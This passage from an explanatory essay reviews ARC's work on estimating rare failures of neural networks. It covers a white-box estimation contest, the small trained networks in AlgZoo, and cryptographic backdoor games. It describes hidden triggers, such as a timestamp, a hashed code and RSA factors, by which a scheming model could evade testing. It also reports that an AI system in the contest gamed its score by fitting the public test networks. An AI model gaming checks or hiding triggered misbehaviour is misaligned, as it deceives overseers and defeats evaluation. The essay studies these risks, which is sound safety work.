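Entrants improved the formulas by tuning them. One multiplied the results of covariance propagation by about 0.992, which cut the squared error by two thirds. Another later found almost the same constant, but nobody could derive it. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a more elaborate correction, fitted layer by layer, that scored 9.97 × 10⁻⁷, which was still worse than plain sampling.

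Formulas were more useful for correcting a sample. Pollsters do something similar when they know that 51% of voters are women but their sample has 55%, and adjust the result. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, used formulas to estimate the average activations at layer 9, where the formulas were still accurate, and compared these estimates with the averages from its 66,048 directions. It then adjusted the final estimate for the difference, which cut the squared error by 17.6% in a test on 50 networks. The team's better entry scored 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

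| Phase 1 entry | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | under 1% (counted as 10%) | 6.62 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Corrected cumulant propagation | 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain random sampling | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chosen directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 64% | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chosen directions with a correction (Team Puffi) | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 48% | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |

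None of the last three methods is mechanistic by ARC's standard, because they all generalize from sampled inputs. The chosen directions are also black-box in the ordinary sense, except for the shortcuts that use the weights. They rely on the network having no added constants and on inputs being equally likely to point in any direction.

### A wider network

For Phase 2, the organizers made the network four times wider and half as deep, which cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. They said they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about that ratio is right, the change made the third-order method's squared error about 500 times smaller.

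jamesrahenry's comparison pointed the same way. Covariance propagation beat plain sampling up to a depth of less than 24 layers at width 64, but up to 48 or more at width 1,024. So a 16-layer network of that width was well inside the range where formulas do better.

One participant's results suggest that the change had a large effect. In September 2026, 504aldo published an entry, then ranked about tenth, in *Everything we tried*. It used ARC's third-order method, which in its original form would have taken 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget by reorganizing the calculation and compressing the older layers' contributions into a smaller space. The entry had a squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and a score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Even unimproved covariance propagation scored 3.93 × 10⁻⁷, about three times better than sampling.

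Fourth-order cumulants took too much computation to track, but 504aldo noticed that a part of them was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. Estimating that part from the covariances roughly halved the squared error without adding computation. ARC had not published this shortcut, and 504aldo could not explain why the pattern holds.

Combining sampling with formulas also worked well in Phase 2. The entry in *Complementary errors beat either branch* took a weighted average of covariance propagation (75%) and a sampled estimate (25%), and scored about 25% better than covariance propagation alone. The two estimates had almost unrelated errors, so averaging them cancelled some of the error in each. But the best purely analytic entries scored far better than this one.

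The leaders' scores were about half of 504aldo's, and the leaders had not explained their methods. 504aldo guessed from their accuracy that they had found a way to track more of the fourth-order information with less computation.

This is good evidence for ARC's prediction in wide networks but no evidence for it in deep, narrow ones. The organizers said at the town hall that they still expected cumulant propagation to beat evenly spread sampling in the long run, and that they planned to build a strong version of evenly spread sampling for comparison. ARC's matching sampling principle doesn't settle the question, because it concerns only *random* sampling, and chosen inputs had beaten random ones by a factor of two or more in Phase 1. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator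 could always beat random sampling outright, is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample.

By early December 2026, neither ARC nor AIcrowd seems to have published a final ranking for either phase, although a participant had written on the contest's forum that the organizers would announce winners on November 15. AIcrowd promised a report on the methods used and had tentatively scheduled a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, for December 11 and 12. The final ranking could differ from the public one, especially for Phase 1, where an entrant calculated that the 50 public networks were unusually easy, with about a 1 in 500 chance of drawing a set that easy.

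### Entries written by AI

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models and wanted to learn how far AI systems could get on a problem with a clear score. By the participants' own accounts, AI systems got quite far. 504aldo disclosed that Claude wrote every line of the entry's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Another entrant wrote an 82-page report on a Phase 1 entry without opening a code editor. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, who placed 133rd of 311 on the public Phase 1 board, notes that nearly every late write-up contained a similar disclosure.

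AI systems could also exploit the clear score. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement in an AI system's program, asked a second AI system to check it, and learned that the first had fitted the program to the public test networks. This could raise an entry's public rank but would not help on the fresh networks. The entrant then banned that way of testing.

The two best public scores in Phase 1 were far better than any published method could explain, as several entrants worked out independently. Both scores disappeared when AIcrowd recalculated the leaderboard. One of the two entrants who had posted them reappeared in the middle of the ranking. The organizers don't appear to have said publicly what was wrong. In a separate case, an entrant found an operation that the counting software undercounted, reported it and declared their own top score invalid.

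The organizers tightened the rules for Phase 2 by banning all computation outside their counting software and combining automated checks with human review. ARC had warned from the start that the software was hackable.

These incidents probably matter beyond this contest, because ARC hopes to have AI systems improve estimators automatically, and a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring will look like progress until somebody checks it. Entrants can also misjudge their own honest entries. One trained a neural network to do the estimation and later discovered that the design's central component had no effect on the answers, although it used 61% of the compute.

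ARC was unsure whether it could draw general lessons from entries written mostly by AI. For example, 504aldo's shortcut improves the score and may reflect a real property of random networks, but the shortcut remains unexplained.

### Averages, not rare failures

The contest did not score methods on rare events or trained models, so a method could do well and still be useless for the Alignment Research Center's ultimate purpose.

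If one input in a million pushed a neuron's activation to 100 instead of its usual value near 1, the neuron's average would change by about 0.0001, and the square of that is 10⁻⁸. Even if this happened to every neuron in the last layer, ignoring it would add only about 10⁻⁸ to an entry's squared error. The best published Phase 1 methods had a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so their designers would have had no reason to look for such inputs.

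Spreading inputs evenly over the sphere is no better than random sampling for finding rare failures. If the triggering directions make up a millionth of the sphere, 66,048 well-spread directions have at most about a 7% chance of including one. For a failure of one in a billion, the chance is below 0.01%. The Phase 1 methods gained their advantage by averaging smooth behavior more efficiently, which doesn't help find a small region where the behavior is different.

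Real prompts also lack the symmetry that these methods need. Choosing input directions works because a Gaussian input is equally likely to point in any direction, but no set of 66,048 sentences is spread evenly over the prompts people might type. The analytic methods from Phase 2 depend on random weights, and ARC acknowledged in its announcement that good white-box estimates are hard to get for trained networks, even tiny ones.

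## Trained networks and the dispute over hidden triggers

Training produces the hidden branches that activate only on a certain signal, so white-box estimation can only help against them if it works on trained networks. So far ARC has partial results for one simple kind of trained network and full estimates for a couple of others with 32 parameters or fewer. Critics, including the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, doubt that anyone can extend this work to a large model with a hard-to-find trigger.

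### One trained layer

Cumulant propagation can fail on a trained network because it drops high-order cumulants that may matter there. Each one may be tiny, but there are very many, and training can produce weights that make them add up instead of cancelling. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key open problem, along with networks whose weights an adversary has chosen. They expect estimators for either kind to need a record of how the weights came about.

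For its two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, the Alignment Research Center has sketched an estimator that would work as follows:

1. Treat the number that enters the output neuron as a polynomial in the inputs.
2. Read the polynomial's coefficients from the advice, which holds one table for each degree.
3. Calculate the number's mean, variance and higher cumulants by multiplying and adding entries from these tables.
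4. Use the cumulants to estimate the network's average output.

With 100 inputs, the third-degree table has 100³, or a million, entries. The advice can be no longer than roughly the list of trained weights, which has one weight per hidden neuron, so the table fits if the hidden layer has about a million neurons. ARC believes an algorithm could keep the tables up to date during training. This is plausible because each coefficient is a sum over the hidden neurons, multiplied by their trained weights, so a small change in the weights changes the coefficients slightly and predictably.

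As of late 2025, step 3 was the unsolved part. It requires computing an infinite sum, which is feasible by brute force only if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. ARC was looking for ways to identify terms it could ignore. It conceded that even a complete solution might run slower than sampling in practice, and that it was studying "a fairly narrow setting".

### Ten parameters, then 432

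ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network ARC describes has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC worked out from the weights that the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the multipliers a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the two inputs fall in. In most regions, this comparison always gives the right answer. In two regions around the line x₀ = x₁, it would always be right only if the multipliers were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs in two thin wedges, which together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. Dividing by the full circle, 2π radians, gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to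 the measured rate.

In one trained network, a few operations on the weights were enough to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Testing a thousand random inputs would have had less than a 10% chance of finding even one error. But the method checks regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the lists.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
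|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it had to look for meaningful parts instead, and found, for example, a neuron that roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one. It could explain five of the 16 hidden neurons this way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC also used the idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate, but it could not turn its partial understanding of the trained network into a good estimate of how often that network is right.

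Sampling is a strong baseline here because the network is so small. Ten thousand runs take roughly 60 million FLOPs, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

ARC invited others to try. One reader found that the network gets every answer right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors by interfering. Readers also described how the network stores the two positions. An ARC researcher replied that such patterns would need to be deduced from the weights, whereas these had mostly been observed by running the network.

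Paul Christiano wrote in the comments on *returning to arc* that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A participant in the white-box contest replied that they had already computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. Their result, 0.953019, matched their sampled figure in every digit. An independent sample would need tens of billions of runs to agree that closely, so the two figures probably came from the same inputs. If so, the participant had sorted the errors on a sample into types, which is useful but is not a mechanistic estimate.

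### Following the training run

Under ARC's "train and explain" plan for larger networks, the explaining algorithm updates the advice at each training step, just as gradient descent updates the weights. If training gradually builds a branch that checks for a date, the algorithm has a chance to record each small change that contributed to it.

The aim has become more specific since 2025. According to a 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, under one of Matolcsi's posts, ARC wants a single explanation for each network that lets the estimator answer typical questions about it. The explanation would not have to list finer details, because the estimator would work them out by using more compute.

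Language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text before they learn to act as assistants, so the explaining algorithm would have to start with that first stage. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might have completed it years earlier and be unwilling to repeat it. He thought ARC's position was that this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

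### A timestamp seen once in a trillion inputs

A made-up case shows what each method could offer against a hidden trigger. Suppose every input to a model includes a 12-digit timestamp, and the model behaves well unless the timestamp is 203201010000, midnight on January 1, 2032. The testers, who don't know this, fill the timestamp with random digits, so the model misbehaves on one test input in a trillion (p = 10⁻¹²). In the first minute of 2032, every real input will trigger the misbehavior.

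A tester who suspected the trigger was a date could try every minute of the next hundred years, which is only about 53 million inputs. The other methods matter when nobody knows what kind of trigger to look for.

Naive sampling with a million runs has a one in a million chance of including the right timestamp. The tester almost certainly reports zero.

Importance sampling depends on whether a partly correct timestamp raises the model's score for misbehaving. If the score rises a little with each correct digit, the tester can change one digit at a time and find the whole timestamp within 120 tries. Drawing each correct digit half the time then produces the full timestamp about once in 4,096 draws, so some 41,000 draws give around ten hits. Weighting each hit by 4,096 × 10⁻¹² and averaging over all the draws gives an estimate near 10⁻¹². If the score stays flat until all 12 digits match, the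 tester can't find the timestamp this way and the estimate is zero.

To extrapolate, the tester must fit a curve to some internal value. Suppose one neuron counts the correct digits. On random timestamps the count averages 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.04. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the chance of reaching 12 at around 10⁻²⁵, more than a trillion times too low, because the real count has a much fatter tail. If no neuron keeps a partial count, the activations in the tester's sample look just like those of a harmless model.

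An explanation of the weights would show that the model misbehaves only if 12 digits all match a specific timestamp. The digits are independent and each matches one time in ten, so the estimate is 10⁻¹², which is exactly right. In this easy case the explanation also contains the timestamp, so the developer could remove the check.

### A trigger behind a hard computation

Now suppose the trigger is an arbitrary 12-digit code, and the weights store only a 256-bit cryptographic hash of it. The model hashes the code in its input and misbehaves if the result matches the stored number. If the hash function is deliberately slow, like those that websites use to protect passwords, and takes a tenth of a second to run, trying all trillion codes would take one processor more than 3,000 years.

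Naive sampling again gives an estimate of zero. Importance sampling does too, because even a code with 11 correct digits produces a hash unrelated to the stored one. Fitting a bell curve to the number of matching bits, which averages 128 out of 256, would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵⁷.

An estimator based on a perfect understanding of the weights would also get this wrong. It would treat the hash as random, giving each code a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of matching the stored number, and would estimate about 10⁻⁷⁷. That estimate would be sensible if the stored number were arbitrary, because almost certainly no code would match it. But someone made this number by hashing a real code. Given that fact, the estimator would immediately give 10⁻¹², without identifying the code.

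| Method | Plain timestamp | Hashed code |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling, a million runs | 0 | 0 |
| Importance sampling | 10⁻¹² if near misses show, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the matches | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Explanation of the weights | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| Explanation of the weights and their origin | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |

Nobody can yet produce the last two rows for a real language model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the code were much longer, no feasible analysis of the stored number could show whether it came from a real code. The weights would then not hold enough usable information, which is a strong argument for ARC's plan to watch the training run.

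### What ARC could prove about backdoors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean function, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a share ε of inputs.
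4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick any two functions that differ on one input and call either one clean, and the defender could do no better than guess.

The defender's task is easier than estimating a probability in advance, because the defender has the suspicious input. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the defender is given this input. Cryptographers had already shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no defender can feasibly find by inspecting the model without a particular input to check.

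With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − dε, up to a constant factor, and never less than a half. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers the class of functions can produce. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. If a trigger affects one input in a trillion and d is a million, dε is a millionth and the defender almost always wins. If d is a trillion, dε is about 1, and the theorem guarantees only a 50% chance of winning.

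To win, the defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, takes a majority vote among them, and checks whether the suspect disagrees with the vote on the input in question. The samples are small enough that most contain no input on which the suspect is wrong. ARC doubts that this would work against a deceptive model. Training produced such a model, so training again from scratch might well produce another. Its trigger would also depend on its reasoning about whether it was in training, whereas the trigger in the game is random.

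With limited computing time, the attacker can win. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can alter a circuit on one input and scramble it so thoroughly that a defender who has that input does barely better than chance at detecting the trigger. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but that it could produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who knew the secret key behind the circuit would spot the trigger easily, so the defender lacks information about how the function was made, as with the hashed code.

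The most encouraging result concerns decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach an answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 end points, the inputs are random bits, and a trigger affects one input in a trillion. The clean and altered trees disagree on every input that matches a triggered input on all the bits either tree checks. Since 2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in a trillion, the two trees together must check at least 40 bits, so at least one checks 20 or more. A tree this size checks that many bits on at most 0.1% of random inputs, so the clean tree is very unlikely to do so on a triggered input. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the tree checks 20 or more bits.

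This defense looks only at how the function computes its answer to the one input, and never runs it on others. The researchers call such defenses mechanistic and would like more examples, but their collaborator Thomas Read found an obstacle. He constructed a logic formula that, with 40 input bits, differs from a simple clean formula on just one input in about a trillion. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible pattern of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender who checked each gate for unusual activity would see nothing odd, even on the trigger input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the trigger, but nobody has a general method for doing this.

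### Signals that no test would include

One of Matolcsi's main objections is that a scheming model could choose a signal that practically never appears in any distribution the testers write. He repeats Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Nobody had factored it when Matolcsi wrote in 2025, but someone presumably will one day, and the model can check the factors with a single multiplication.

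Testers can't write the factors into a test because they don't know them. A random guess would be right with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimator would give a number that small, and training the model to lower it would have no noticeable effect amid the noise of training. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected more sophisticated versions of the method to handle it, but that he knew of no proposed solution.

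He also doubted that testers could write the right distributions for less extreme triggers. They would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without expecting misbehavior on any particular input. Hilton's suggestion of randomizing the details of newspaper articles helps if the signal is a date, but helps much less if the signal is of a kind nobody has thought of.

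In the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano has since described another use of estimates that partly avoids this problem. A developer could estimate how likely it is that investigating something the model is doing now would reveal something horribly wrong. He expects the estimate to jump when a model starts to take over. If the factors appeared in an input, the estimator would have that input, like the defender in ARC's game, so the tiny chance of its appearing would no longer matter.

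This seems to me the most promising answer to the RSA example, but the warning would come on the day of the attempt, so a developer could not use it to decide whether to release the model. Christiano also concedes that the approach would fail if the model could take over in a way that the investigation would miss.

### What an explanation would leave out

Matolcsi's main worry is that the explanation may leave out scheming. As he understood the plan in 2025, ARC would search for the explanation that scored best on some measure of quality, with the search limited to a fixed percentage of the compute used in training. The search would explain whatever raised the score most per unit of compute, and he saw no reason why that would include scheming.

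The plan has to leave some things unexplained. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nothing inside the network explains. But a search that leaves too much unexplained might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" and miss the deception behind it. A search that tries to explain too much could waste its compute. For example, if a model contains the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any connection between them, the search might end up rediscovering gravity.

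In the comments, a defender of the plan compared this with training. Gradient descent learns a good model of the world without anyone specifying which facts to memorize and which to derive from general rules, and the right score for explanations might make such instructions unnecessary too. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent has an easier job because it keeps whatever improves the model's predictions. An explanation must reliably cover scheming, which doesn't improve those predictions, while ignoring countless other details that don't improve them either. He could not see what kind of score would do that.

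In an apparent 2026 reply, Christiano said ARC had dropped the part of the plan that caused the problem. It now expects to explain everything a network has learned, so nothing has to be left out to save space. For a chess program, that includes how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. Only the outside data would still have to be described with plain facts, and ARC would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so the search would have to break it down.

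This is a better answer than the one from 2025, and it makes the plan easier to test. It is also more ambitious, as acknowledged in the same reply, because ARC must now explain all of a network when it cannot yet explain one with 432 parameters. It does not fully settle the question about triggers. According to the reply, the explanation will give good answers to typical questions, but a very specific question may need extra advice of its own. "What does the model do when it sees this code?" is such a question. If accuracy is only an average over random questions, an explanation could omit a branch that matters on one input in a trillion and lose almost no accuracy. ARC hopes that following the training run would reveal the branch anyway, because training put it there.

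The data also pose difficulties, because the behavior of a model that searches the web or runs code depends on things outside its weights. The plan is to learn, by prediction, roughly the same facts about the environment that the model could have learned, and then deduce the rest. According to the reply, ARC has given this problem less attention and has to decide which facts to include, so part of Matolcsi's question about the budget now applies to the data.

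### How far the critics have moved

Besides doubting particular steps, Matolcsi called accurate low probability estimation "extremely hard, potentially impossible", partly because a chatbot could reach a given sentence by many unlikely routes. He also thought that ARC's fallback, knowing as much as the model does about its own signal, led back to the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. While planning, a schemer would work out how likely the signal is, and following probabilities through the network on ordinary inputs would not obviously reveal that estimate.

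He put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. He still thought experiments with "radically simpler" tools could be fairly useful, especially for training models to resist failures too rare for adversarial training to find. He thought ARC might stumble on a practical technique along the way, and compared this with how interpretability researchers came upon sparse autoencoders.

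A researcher at ARC also conceded some points, writing that the objections that worried them most included tiny estimates getting lost in the noise. They argued that a formal theory of explanations for neural networks would be valuable even if the detailed plan changed. After further discussion, they agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the question of facts that come from data, and said that restricting the method to formally defined inputs and catastrophes would not be especially compelling.

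A mathematician who had spent about three months on a trial at ARC changed his mind in the other direction. He had thought ARC was wrong to look for a single theory combining logical proof with statistical guesswork, and that its examples from number theory didn't support one. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him otherwise. If surprising behavior in a circuit generally has a cause in its structure, a list of such causes would have to include both proofs and statistical arguments. But he still expected the approach to help little where deception relies on cryptography, as with the hashed code, and wanted ARC to spend more time on particular systems and less on general questions of logic.

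These changes of mind are about whether the theory makes sense. Nobody on either side has shown that it can be used to find a hidden trigger in a trained network.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano describes ARC's work as resting on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to hold, is essentially the no-coincidence principle. Matolcsi found the principle plausible but dubious. His most awkward example for it was the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square table of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason why. ARC therefore had to believe that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the reason.

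The second bet, to which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it through training. Gradient descent finds behaviors far more complicated than any that mathematicians have explained by hand. ARC hopes a similar search can find the explanations, using compute that grows no faster than the compute needed for training. The evidence from AlgZoo is unfavorable so far, because people still do most of the work by hand and get stuck on networks with a few hundred parameters. But this is only weak evidence about how well an automated search would work, and ARC has not yet built one.

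Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of finding explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, extending this to networks trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't, including the probability of very rare failures. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and thinks few other projects offer as much. He thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that current safety methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup in case they do.

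A project with low odds of success is easier to justify if failure shows quickly. Christiano says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He wrote this after the white-box contest opened in June 2026, so even six months runs to about the end of the year. He has not said publicly which result would make him give up, though he has written that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training.
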